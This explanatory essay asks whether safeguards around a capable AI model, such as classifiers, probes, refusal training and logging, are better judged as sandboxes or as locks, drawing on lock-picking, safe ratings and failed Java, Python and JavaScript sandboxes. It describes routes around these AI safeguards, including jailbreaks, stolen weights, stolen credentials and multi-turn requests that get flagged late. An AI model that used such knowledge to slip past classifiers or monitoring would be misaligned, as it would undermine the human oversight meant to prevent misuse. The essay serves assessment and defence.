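# Are safeguards wrapped around dangerous AI capabilities more like sandboxes or locks?

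## What is being judged when a capable model is wrapped in safeguards

AI companies sell access to large language models, programs that answer requests in text and increasingly carry out long computer tasks unaided. Some abilities of the strongest models are dangerous if misused. For example, a model that finds security flaws for a browser's makers will also find them for a thief. Removing this ability would deprive the browser's makers of it too, so AI companies often leave it in and put safeguards around the model.

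Regulators, customers and the companies' own staff have to decide how far to trust that arrangement. They can borrow standards from two older technologies, the software sandbox, which confines a running program, and the lock, which slows down a burglar. The two fail in different ways, so evidence that a sandbox is sound would not show much about a lock.

The "capable core" is the underlying model, which keeps its dangerous abilities whatever safeguards surround it. A "wrapper safeguard" is anything that limits what users get from the core without removing those abilities, such as training the core to refuse, separate models that read the traffic, or rules about who gets access.

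### One core, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release, both run on the same weights, which are the numbers that training produces and which hold everything the model can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this disruptive. The arrangement has lasted, apart from a suspension of under three weeks in June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions as a single underlying model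 too.

Every Fable user sends requests to the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and the system card gives an idea of how much Fable's safeguards hold back. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner never allowed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers when Fable's safeguards are triggered, succeeded in 8.8%. The test left out the browser's own sandbox, so neither figure measures how often a model could break into a real Firefox. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological and chemical weapons.

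### The path of one request

Suppose a user pastes the source code of a web server into Fable 5 and asks for a list of its security flaws. The request would be worded the same whether the user maintains the server or wants to break into it.

Access rules apply before any model reads the request. Fable is open to everyone. Mythos 5 went first to existing partners, and organisations can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. At launch, Anthropic also planned a version of Fable for biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards left on. The access check therefore determines both who gets in and which later layers apply.

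The core then begins to process the text, producing activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on its way to an answer. The classifiers start running at this stage. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks what it judges harmful. A probe is a classifier that takes very little compute because it reads the core's activations instead of its text. Anthropic says that Fable's cyber safeguards use a probe to screen all traffic and a language model to classify anything the probe flags, then combine the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers, and work on building rival frontier models.

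In an earlier account of its classifiers, Anthropic said it used two stages to reduce cost and annoyance to users. The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges because a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, and the expensive classifier runs only on the flagged exchanges.

The core may also decline a request itself. Refusal training teaches it to turn down harmful requests, and a refusal is just another answer that the core writes. If the core answers the request instead, a classifier reads that answer too. Anthropic's first system of this kind had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The company later merged them because an answer can look harmless alone but harmful next to its question.

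Fable's classifiers will probably block the web-server request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists searching for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous tasks, which the classifiers block even though many of the people asking are defenders. In the app, Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the user sees a notice saying so. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal labeled with a category, unless they have switched on the fallback. At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. That figure counts sessions instead of requests and includes cases the classifiers were right to block, so it is not the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks.

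The last safeguard is the log. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for these models' prompts and answers on every platform that offers them. The log is kept for batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many exchanges or accounts instead of judging each exchange alone. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that theft of a customer's credentials is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

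This layer has already changed more than the others. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, law firms and healthcare providers objected to the storage, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. When Anthropic launched the next version, Fable 5.1, it announced a scheme that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and receive the automated warnings directly, so Anthropic's employees don't need to look. OpenAI had already announced a comparable scheme in August. Until Anthropic's is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that the real-time classifiers still apply to all their traffic. Those customers therefore keep the layers that act during an exchange but, for now, not the review of past exchanges.

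### Sandboxes and locks

A sandbox limits what a running program can access, even if the program is buggy or malicious. A browser's sandbox, for example, should keep code from a web page away from the files on the disk. If the code reaches those files, the sandbox has a defect.

A lock offers a weaker guarantee than a sandbox because it is only meant to delay whoever tries to open it. A sensible buyer asks how long the delay will last and whether anyone will come by in that time. A safe may have worked as advertised even if a skilled thief opens it after a night's work.

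Anthropic's stated aim for Fable is that of a lock. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a wrapper safeguard, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic conceded at launch that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and set out to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them at scale. The same announcement introduces Fable as a model "made safe for general use", which a casual reader could easily take as a promise of complete prevention. An assessor should use the weaker wording because it can be tested by asking for whom jailbreaks are slow and costly, and who detects them.

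The lock comparison is much older than language models. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, which Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces for a university course. They listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, then added two from physical security, which they warned fit computers only imperfectly.

One is the work factor, which means comparing the effort needed to get past a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be plenty against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Many computer mechanisms, they wrote, can be defeated only by finding an error in them, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. The time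 needed to find a jailbreak is hard to estimate for the same reason. A thousand hours of testing without finding one is some evidence about the next thousand hours, but it doesn't allow a calculation like the one for the password.

The other is compromise recording, where a mechanism does not prevent a loss but reliably reveals it. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, where a thief can reach the papers only by wrecking the cabinet. They thought this suited computers badly because a clever intruder could undo the traces. It seems to suit a model on a company's own servers better, because ordinary users cannot reach the logs. The remedy is weaker, though, because a company that finds weapons instructions in last week's log cannot take them back, whereas an army that learns its battle plan was stolen can replace it.

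### What the guard would have to satisfy

The standard for sandboxes is stricter. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them could write their own programs for it and might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against what that program's user is allowed to do. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation.

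- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the guard, no certificate for the system means anything.
- The system must always invoke it, for every program, the operating system included.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct. Operating systems of the day ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate that much code.

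Fable's classifiers do fairly well on constant invocation. The probe screens all traffic, though the more accurate classifier runs only on what the probe passes to it. The larger gap is that someone who stole the weights would have the core without the classifiers. Anthropic concedes that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities in this or a similar way. The stolen model would keep its refusal training, but this isn't a separate check that the system can invoke, because the tendency to refuse is part of the same computation that would otherwise write the harmful answer.

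Tamper-proofing separates the classifier from refusal training more sharply. A user of Fable cannot edit the classifier's code or weights, so it is probably tamper-proof in Anderson's sense, at least as much as other software on a company's servers. A user can still mislead it, but Anderson's requirement does not cover that failure. With refusal training, the distinction between altering the safeguard and misleading it more or less disappears, because the user's text steers the whole core, including the refusals.

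Neither safeguard is small enough to verify. Both consist of learned weights, and nobody can read through those and prove that every harmful request ends in a refusal. Anderson also asked for a formal definition of "secure" that the guard could be proved to meet, and no such definition exists for harmful requests.

That missing statement seems to deserve more attention than the size of the networks. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* distinguishes a protection system, which states the rules, from a reference monitor, which enforces them. The rules specify which subjects may perform which operations on which objects, such as whether a particular process may write to a particular file. The computer can look up the answer, which does not depend on what the process is trying to achieve. The enforcement may have bugs, but everybody can agree on what counts as a bug.

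A classifier has to recognise what an exchange means. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples it generates from rules in ordinary language, such as that the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals. Most exchanges fall clearly on one side of such a rule. The web-server request does not, because its text doesn't show who is asking or why, so even a classifier that understood the text perfectly would get some requests like it wrong. The meaning of an exchange can also emerge over many turns. In one run of hacking tasks, the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, but on average only after 27 turns, whereas a reference monitor would check each step before allowing it.

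Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults says that a mechanism should list what it permits and refuse everything else, because a mistake then causes a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon notices. A mechanism that lists what it forbids tends to fail by letting things through, and the failure may go unnoticed in normal use. Classifiers that look for harm work in this second way. Anthropic partly addresses the problem with a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. This moves the system some way towards the safer default, but it also blocks some honest users' work.

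None of this proves that sandboxes do better in practice, since a boundary that engineers can specify exactly may still have many vulnerabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder also reported that every penetration exercise on a large general-purpose system had succeeded, even where the designers had made security an important objective.

### Security practice applied to jailbreaks

Anthropic has borrowed heavily from security engineering. It describes Fable's layers as "defense in depth", the idea that several imperfect barriers together make misuse very difficult. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, much as security teams grade software flaws. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many distinct offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into an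 attack, and how easily someone else could find it. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, where outside researchers report security flaws, to collect cyber jailbreaks of Fable.

The case for grading and reporting jailbreaks like software flaws is mostly practical. Someone has to decide which report to deal with first, and a shared scale is better than an argument each time. The case against is that a software flaw is usually in a specific part of the code, where a good patch removes it, while a jailbreak has no such location. Retraining a classifier makes a jailbreak technique work less often, perhaps far less often, but can also block more harmless requests. Grading and reporting can still carry over to jailbreaks, but it is much more doubtful that "fixed" means the same thing in both fields, so a company's claim to have "patched" a jailbreak deserves scrutiny.

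### Six questions for an assessor

The labels settle little by themselves, so an assessor does better to put the same questions to locks, sandboxes and AI safeguards alike.

1. How long does the barrier hold? The measure is attack effort: the expert hours, queries or money that someone needs to get past it. Who did the testing, and how do they compare with the attackers who matter?
2. Where does the guard run? An in-process sandbox runs inside the same program as the code it has to contain. Can whatever corrupts the guarded program reach the guard as well?
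3. How often do attackers get past it? A count needs a period and a rule for what to include. It should also cover zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is public. How many successes never come to light?
4. How many flaws does that take? An exploit chain is a series of separate flaws that an attacker uses one after another because no single one is enough. Does each layer need a flaw of its own, or can one trick defeat several?
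5. How do defenders close holes, and how fast? In software there is a patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible in public code and its reaching users. Does a repair also stop close variants, and does the supply of holes ever run low?
6. Who notices attempts? It could be the company, the customer or nobody. Does the warning arrive while there is still something to prevent?

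## Rating a barrier by the time it buys, as is done with locks and safes

English lockmakers once sold their best locks as impossible to pick. Joseph Bramah, a London locksmith, said that no skill could produce a tool to open his first design. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1860 commented that he had assumed nobody could do what he could not see how to do himself. A picker eventually advertised that he could open Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and he almost always could. Within days or weeks, one of Bramah's employees altered the design, and a lecturer at the Royal Institution later called the new version perfectly secure.

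Hobbs and Dodd made a more modest claim for the alteration in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), writing that a picker could still use the same approach but that "it would add to the time" he needed. Safe testers and the engineers who guard nuclear sites now judge barriers in much the same way, by the time they add.

### Fifty-one hours with the Bramah lock

Bramah's shop in Piccadilly displayed one of its improved padlocks and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. The padlock stayed in the window unpicked for decades. Then, according to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, Alfred Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 on behalf of the American lock company Day & Newell. Hobbs therefore had a commercial interest in discrediting English locks. The treatise is not neutral either, since Dodd worked partly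 from Hobbs's materials and Hobbs corrected the sheets, but it prints both the arbitrators' report and the Bramah firm's objections.

Three arbitrators gave Hobbs thirty days and a room to himself to open the padlock. He opened it on 23 August 1851, after 51 hours in the room spread over 16 days. Admirers of such locks had counted millions or even billions of possible settings, which would take many lifetimes to try one by one, but Hobbs did not have to do that. The number of combinations measures the strength of a lock, or of a four-letter password, only if guessing is the quickest way in.

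The Bramah firm paid but protested that nobody had watched Hobbs at work and that the arbitrators had not tried the key until he finished. He had also screwed a fixed apparatus to the wood around the lock, which the firm thought somebody would have discovered on a real iron door. These objections seem fair, but they hardly change the result. The trial measured how long the lock alone could delay a man whom nobody was trying to catch, and who could keep his progress from one day to the next.

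The time also depends on who picks the lock. Smyth, a defender of the Bramah lock, later reported that Hobbs's best workman had failed to open an ordinary Bramah box lock, and that another man had spent a year of evenings on a cellar-door lock without success. Hobbs took fifty-one hours to open this padlock, but most burglars would probably have needed far longer or given up.

A month before, Hobbs had needed only 25 minutes to open a lock by Chubb, the other famous English maker, on the door of a London vault. Chubb's "detector" lock was an early attempt to build monitoring into a barrier. Clumsy tampering made it jam, and the owner found out when he next used his key, which might have been days later. As Hobbs and Dodd pointed out, the detector was meant to reveal an attempt rather than prevent one. It worked against clumsy pickers, but Hobbs was skilled enough to open the lock without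 setting off the detector. He then locked it again in 7 minutes, so the owner would have found nothing wrong.

### What a safe's rating covers

Modern safes carry ratings in minutes. The main American standard is UL 687, published by the testing company UL as *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), and its best-known classes are TL-15 and TL-30. Safe & Vault Store, a retailer, explains that TL stands for "tool" and that the number is how many minutes of net working time the safe must resist attack. Net time counts only the minutes the testers spend working on the safe. According to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, two testers see the drawings before they attack the safe, and the clock stops when they change tools. A real attack therefore usually takes longer than the rated time, even for people as well prepared as the testers.

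The standard also has to define what counts as getting in. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, a safe in either class fails if the testers open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through the door or front face. The classification describes TL-15 as a "limited degree of protection" against common mechanical and electrical hand tools. A safe that passes has held for at least the rated time under these conditions, but the test does not establish how much longer it would have held.

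Many attacks fall outside those conditions. UL's 2009 summary of the standard has separate classes for cutting torches (TRTL) and for torches plus explosives (TXTL), so a TL-30 rating doesn't measure resistance to either. An ordinary TL-15 or TL-30 test covers only the door and front face, and a buyer who wants all six sides tested needs a class ending in X6. Another page from Safe & Vault Store says the ordinary ratings cover the outer walls and leave out only the roof and floor, which is more than UL's wording supports.

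A rating in minutes means little without the other test conditions. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three levels for gun safes and other home security containers under a related standard. At the first level, the container must resist one technician with common hand tools for five minutes. The second and third levels both last ten minutes, but the third allows the most advanced tools and tolerates a hole of only two square inches instead of six.

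A jailbreak time measured in hours needs the same details: how many people tried, how skilled they were, which tools they had, what they already knew about the safeguard, and which of the model's answers counted as a success. The statement "It took experts 100 hours" leaves out nearly all of these.

### Delay only helps after the alarm

A safe's rating becomes useful once someone compares it with how fast help arrives. Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, turned this comparison into a general rule for computer networks, which he called time-based security and presented in *Time-based security explained* (1998). The rule is

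P > D + R

where P is the protection time, meaning how long the barrier holds, D is the time until someone detects the attack, and R is the time until someone stops it. If P is larger than the sum, the defenders arrive before the attacker finishes.

For example, a safe might hold for 30 minutes, with an alarm that sounds within 2 minutes of the first blow and guards who arrive 15 minutes after the alarm. The guards would then arrive within 17 minutes of the first blow, at least 13 minutes before the safe gives way. Each of the other rows changes one part of this example.

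| Case | P (min) | D (min) | R (min) | Time to spare (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and guards work as planned | 30 | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| Sensor notices the attack late | 30 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Burglars bring better tools | 10 | 2 | 15 | −7 |
| Guards are far away | 30 | 2 | 40 | −12 |
| No alarm from Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 8 a.m. | 30 | 3,720 | 15 | −3,705 |

In the last row, a safe twice as strong would still fall short by about 61 hours. The owner would get much more from a cheap alarm than from better steel.

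Engineers who protect nuclear sites use a slightly different form of this rule. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, requires the response to take less time than the attacker still needs after the first detection. He calls the last point on the attacker's path where an alarm can still bring the guards in time the critical detection point. For the 30-minute safe and guards 15 minutes away, it comes just before minute 15. If the sensors detect the attacker only after that, the guards will arrive too late to stop the theft, however many sensors there are and however good they are.

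The time an intruder spends on a barrier before the first alarm therefore does not help the guards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes the same point in its handbook on physical protection, where it also acknowledges that "all barriers can eventually be defeated". The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* adds up the time needed to get through every wall and door and to walk between them, but it counts only the time after the first detection, so a fence with no sensor adds nothing if the intruder climbs it undetected, however long that takes.

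Detection is also useless without a response. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked his own plane and told ground control, so detection took almost no time. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning without a Swiss fighter escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

P, the time a barrier holds, is hard to estimate for computers. Burglars' tools have known effects on steel, but nobody can say how long a firewall will withstand an attack that hasn't been invented yet. Schwartau recommends assuming that P is zero. The exposure time, during which an intruder can do as he likes, is then D + R, the time needed to detect him and respond. In Schwartau's example of a jewellery shop with a plain glass window, detection takes 1 second and the police take 2 minutes, so the owner should ask how much a thief can carry off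 in 121 seconds. For a computer network, he calculates an exposure time of 9 minutes and 10 seconds, even if staff need only five minutes to reach a place where they can act.

Setting P to zero is prudent, but it discards information. A lock that delayed Hobbs for 51 hours is better than one that delayed him for 25 minutes, even if neither figure is a guarantee. For most purposes it seems more sensible to use a low estimate of P from skilled testers, then check whether the defence would still work if that estimate were several times too high.

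P is measured in elapsed time, while attack effort is often counted in working hours. The two were closely linked for Hobbs, who worked alone on a single padlock, but 51 people who could divide his 51 hours of labour perfectly would have finished in one hour. People attacking an AI model can work in parallel from many places and automate some of their attempts, so a barrier that takes many expert hours to break may still delay them only briefly.

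### When one technique opens a whole product line

A rating also assumes that each attacker starts more or less from scratch. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) defines a class break as a vulnerability that breaks a whole class of systems instead of a single one. Its examples come from computing, where a flaw in an operating system can expose every machine that runs it, but mechanical locks have had class breaks too.

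Wels and Gonggrijp (2005), of a Dutch lockpicking club, reported that lock bumping opened a wide range of expensive mechanical locks, usually in under 30 seconds, with little training and no substantial damage. In a master-keyed building, each lock opens both with its own key and with a master key that opens many others. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), the computer scientist Matt Blaze warned that anyone with the key to one such lock could gain access to the whole system and leave no evidence. He knew of no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the system.

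The two locks Hobbs picked give a rough idea of how much longer it takes to discover a technique than to repeat it. He had already picked a Chubb lock in front of witnesses at the Exhibition when he opened the vault door in 25 minutes, so that was close to the time needed to repeat a known technique. The Bramah padlock required him to learn that particular lock. The 51 hours he spent in the room with it don't include his earlier work, when, according to the Bramah firm, he made instruments from a wax impression.

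If finding a technique takes F hours and each use of it takes r hours, the average time per lock over n locks is F/n + r. If the technique takes 51 hours to find and 30 seconds to use, opening the first lock takes just over 51 hours, but the average over a thousand locks is about three and a half minutes. The two figures come from different locks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the time to a first success can be a poor guide to the safety of everyone who owns the same product.

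Class breaks can also make a barrier fail the timing rule. Once the technique is public, P, the time the barrier holds, falls for every owner at once to the time it takes to use the technique. A door that can now be opened in half a minute fails if the alarm takes 2 minutes and the response takes 15, whatever the door's earlier rating. If the technique leaves no trace, as with Blaze's, the break-in may never be detected, which makes D, the detection time, unlimited.

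Keeping a class break secret is an unreliable defence. Blaze first circulated his finding quietly among locksmiths and the police, and published it when he saw signs that criminals had learned the details. People then wrote to tell him that locksmiths and criminals had long passed down similar techniques as folklore. Some attackers may therefore use a class break for years before researchers publish it.

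### How burglars get in

Most burglars never test how long it takes to pick a lock. *Victimization During Household Burglary* (Catalano, 2010) uses the US government's crime survey to estimate that there were 3.7 million household burglaries a year from 2003 to 2007, of which about 3.1 million were completed. In 63% of the completed burglaries, the burglar used no force. In about 1.03 million a year, the burglar came in through an open or unlocked door or window, and in roughly 118,000 the burglar had a key. The burglar picked a lock or window in only about 64,000, or 2% of completed burglaries.

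The survey depends on what victims noticed, and skilled lock picking leaves few traces. In another 75,000 cases, the burglar got through a locked door or window by unknown means. Counting all of these as picking would raise the share only to about 4.5%. Some victims whose locks were picked may also have wrongly concluded that they forgot to lock up, and the survey can't correct for this.

Force against the lock is more common. Victims reported a removed or tampered door handle or lock in about 276,000 completed burglaries (9%). British figures for force are higher. ADT, which sells alarms, reports in *The 2025 burglary report* (2025) that 27% of burglars force a lock and 21% find a door unlocked. Budd (1999) reported from the British Crime Survey that most burglars who got in used force, though 22% came through an open window or unlocked door. Many burglars break the lock, so "most burglars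 go round the lock" is a fair summary only if it means that they don't pick it.

Lock picking may be rare partly because locks make it too slow for an ordinary burglar, who then looks for an open window, so its rarity doesn't show that better locks are pointless. The survey covers only attempted burglaries, so it misses any that a good lock discouraged. But the IAEA warns that the absence of challenges to a site's defences does not prove that the defences deterred anyone.

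The figures do support what the IAEA calls balanced protection, where an attacker meets comparably effective measures whichever route he takes. For an AI company, the ways around a classifier would include stealing the model's weights, using a customer's stolen credentials and switching to a rival model with weaker safeguards. Making the classifier resist jailbreaks for twice as long would not block any of these routes.

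### What to expect if AI safeguards are locks

If wrapper safeguards are like locks, skilled people with enough time will get past all of them, including those that have held for years. Bramah's padlock had held for years when Hobbs picked it, within weeks of accepting the challenge. Years without a known jailbreak would be evidence against the comparison only if capable people had spent those years trying and had good reason to report success.

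Better safeguards should then increase the expert hours needed for each jailbreak, rather than stop jailbreaks altogether. It should be possible to rank two safeguards by giving the same testers the same time, tools and definition of success. The results would go out of date, though, because publishing a technique that works against many safeguards should sharply reduce the hours needed to break each of them. An assessor should therefore ask for the date of a test as well as its result.

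If safeguards are like locks, delay also helps little without an alarm and somebody to act on it. Extra hours of resistance are useful if the AI company can detect the attempts and suspend the account before the attacker has a working jailbreak. If nobody looks until after the harmful answers have gone out, the extra hours only postpone the harm.

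## Checking where the guard runs, and why sandboxes inside the guarded program were given up

A lock is separate from what it protects, and a burglar cannot use the jewellery in a safe to open the door. An in-process sandbox, however, shares a process with the code it guards. A process is a running program together with the memory the operating system reserves for it.

An in-process sandbox has practical advantages. Code in the same process can share data directly, whereas two processes have to copy whatever they exchange. The sandbox also works on any operating system that runs the language. Java had one for more than 25 years, and programmers built others for Python and JavaScript. The people who maintained all three now advise anyone running code from strangers to put the barrier outside the program.

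### Java's Security Manager

In the 1990s, web pages began to include small Java programs called applets, which ran on the visitor's computer. Java's Security Manager kept applets away from the visitor's files and most of the network. According to *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, this was feasible at first because the standard library had only eight packages. Library code could call the Security Manager before every sensitive operation, and a simple rule let local code do anything and applets almost nothing.

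The library soon grew, and from Java 1.2 each piece of code could have its own set of permissions. Suppose an applet calls a library method, which calls another that tries to open a file. The library calls the Security Manager, which checks back through the chain of callers and blocks the access if any of them lacks permission. This is meant to stop the applet from using trusted code to open the file.

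Some trusted code has to break this rule. For example, a program with no right to read files may need the local time, and Java has to read its own time-zone file to provide it. The library method therefore reads the file using its own permission, and the Security Manager doesn't check the code that called the method. Whoever writes the method has to make sure that no caller can use the exception for anything else.

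*JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) counts over 1,000 methods that had to check for permission and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges. If developers have a 99.9% chance of getting each of 2,200 methods right, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that every method is right is 0.999²²⁰⁰, or about 11%. For ten methods it would be 99%. Real mistakes are not independent and many are harmless, but the calculation gives an idea of how careful developers have to be when a guard has so many parts.

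The Security Manager was also an object inside the running Java program, so a flaw elsewhere in Java could let code switch it off and avoid all further permission checks. That would violate Anderson's rule that nobody may tamper with the guard.

### Sixty-one Java exploits

Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, called Java criminals' number one attack vector in 2013 and 2014. For *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits, and 61 remained after they discarded those that did not run and merged duplicates. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely. The official identifiers for the flaws behind the collection, where they exist, date from 2003 to 2013. The researchers then sorted the weaknesses that the exploits relied on into nine classes.

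| Weakness | Exploits that use it (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Use of internal classes that are off limits to untrusted code | 32 |
| Loading of classes that should be out of reach | 31 |
| Creation of new code with full privileges | 31 |
| Reflection, which lets a program inspect and change its own parts | 28 |
| Trusted code that unwittingly acts for untrusted code | 22 |
| Methods that behave differently depending on what calls them | 22 |
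| Method handles, an alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Errors in restoring stored objects or in tracking their types | 9 |
| Trusted code that runs an attacker's code with full privileges | 7 |

An exploit can appear in several rows. More than half of the original 87 came from one research company, Security Explorations, so the shares partly reflect what its staff chose to look for.

Some of the rows describe features rather than mistakes. Programmers want reflection for debuggers and testing tools, but it also lets code get around the rules that hide one part of a program from another. Holzinger and colleagues estimated that redesigning the methods in the sixth row would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits. Another 28 exploits worked in a single step and relied on various kinds of flaw in different components, so no single redesign would have removed them all.

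Java's developers extended the list of internal packages that untrusted code may not touch, from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a later update of Java 8. Holzinger and colleagues considered this growth dangerous because they thought such restrictions were very hard to enforce securely. They also found that patches often fixed only the reported flaw. With minor changes, an exploit for one 2013 flaw in Java 7 still worked on Java 8 more than two years later.

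### Why the maintainers removed it

OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and permanently disabled it in JDK 24, released in March 2025. Applets had disappeared, and hardly any other programs switched the Security Manager on. In Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of those that did granted their code every permission. It was also slow, and OpenJDK judged that it could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. Neither the proposal to deprecate it nor the proposal to disable it gives frequent escapes as the main reason.

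The other reason was the work of maintaining the Security Manager, which is more closely related to the escapes. Its checks ran through the whole library, so developers had to review every new library feature with it in mind, and attackers had many places to look for a mistake. About 4,000 tests had accumulated around it, some of them to make sure that old escapes stayed closed, and the maintainers expected to delete over 50,000 lines of code.

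Mullan and Buckley now recommend confining Java from outside, with containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own restrictions. Peter Firmstone, in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, objected on the grounds of least privilege, the principle that each piece of code should have only the permissions it needs. He seems to be right that something is lost, because an outer sandbox treats the whole Java program as one unit and cannot give a suspect library fewer rights than the code around it. Mullan and Buckley offered no replacement for that ability.

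### Three years of pysandbox

The Python case is more clearly about escapes. In 2010, a developer called Tav challenged Python's core developers to break a sandbox he had written, and it was soon broken. Victor Stinner still thought the idea was promising, so he added more protections and published the result as pysandbox 1.0 that June. The design hid dangerous functions from untrusted code and left most of Python available. In *Add a frozendict builtin type*, Stinner (2012) acknowledged that this was mostly a blacklist, so any omission would be a vulnerability.

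Omissions did turn up in pysandbox. Stinner (2013) reports in *The pysandbox project is broken* that the first vulnerability was found three months after the release and the second just after he had fixed the first. More followed seven months later. In the autumn of 2013, participants in a security challenge targeting pysandbox found two new flaws in less than a day. One let them read files on the disk through a feature unrelated to opening files. Stinner fixed both, but he took the file-reading flaw as proof that nobody could put a secure sandbox inside the standard version of Python.

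His reasons were that the sandbox depended on the whole core of Python, which had more than 126,000 lines of C, and that a single bug anywhere in it could be enough for an escape. That is much more code than Anderson had thought anyone could validate, since a line of C usually becomes several instructions.

The other reason was that each repair also restricted what honest programmers could do. By the end, they could not even delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures. Stinner thought the sandbox was useless for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)".

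Stinner worked on pysandbox alone in his spare time, and a larger team might have kept it going longer. But he had spent three years on the design while colleagues told him it was unsafe, so he had every reason to want it to work. When another developer remarked that operating-system sandboxes were more secure but not portable, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2013), replied in *The pysandbox project is broken* that he did not believe in portable security. He also praised Stinner for publishing a negative result. The pysandbox project page now advises people to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite".

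### The long life of vm2

vm2 runs untrusted JavaScript inside a Node.js application, Node.js being the usual way to run JavaScript outside a browser. It puts stand-in objects between the untrusted code and the application's real ones, so that every interaction should pass through the guard. In an old description of the library, its creator Patrik Simek listed among its features that it "is immune to all known methods of attacks".

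For years, little contradicted him. Vonblankenburg (2023), in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*, found no GitHub security advisories for vm2 in its first eight years, then eight in the year to July 2023, seven of them within four months. By then, more than 200,000 projects on GitHub used it. The years without advisories were poor evidence that the sandbox was secure, as were the decades Bramah's padlock spent in his shop window for the security of the lock.

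In the spring of 2023, four vm2 releases in a row, 3.9.15 to 3.9.18, each fixed a security hole left open by the one before. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023) covers two of these holes, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Then a researcher reported flaws, and the main contributor admitted in vm2's *Discontinued* discussion to being unable to fix them. Simek ended the project in July. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* told users that two critical flaws would stay unfixed and that code demonstrating them would be public from September.

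The main contributor blamed Node.js, which handled some calls from the sandbox before vm2 could put its stand-ins in place. In Anderson's terms, the system did not always invoke the guard. The maintainers thought they would have reached this point eventually, even with more help.

In January 2026, heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported that Simek had revived vm2 in October 2025 and that users already had to install a fix for another escape rated 9.8. By early December 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* listed 45 entries for the year. Some are data leaks or ways to crash the application rather than full escapes, and others work only if the application's owner has enabled a risky option. Roughly a dozen describe something an earlier fix missed, including a way around the fix for a flaw from 2023.

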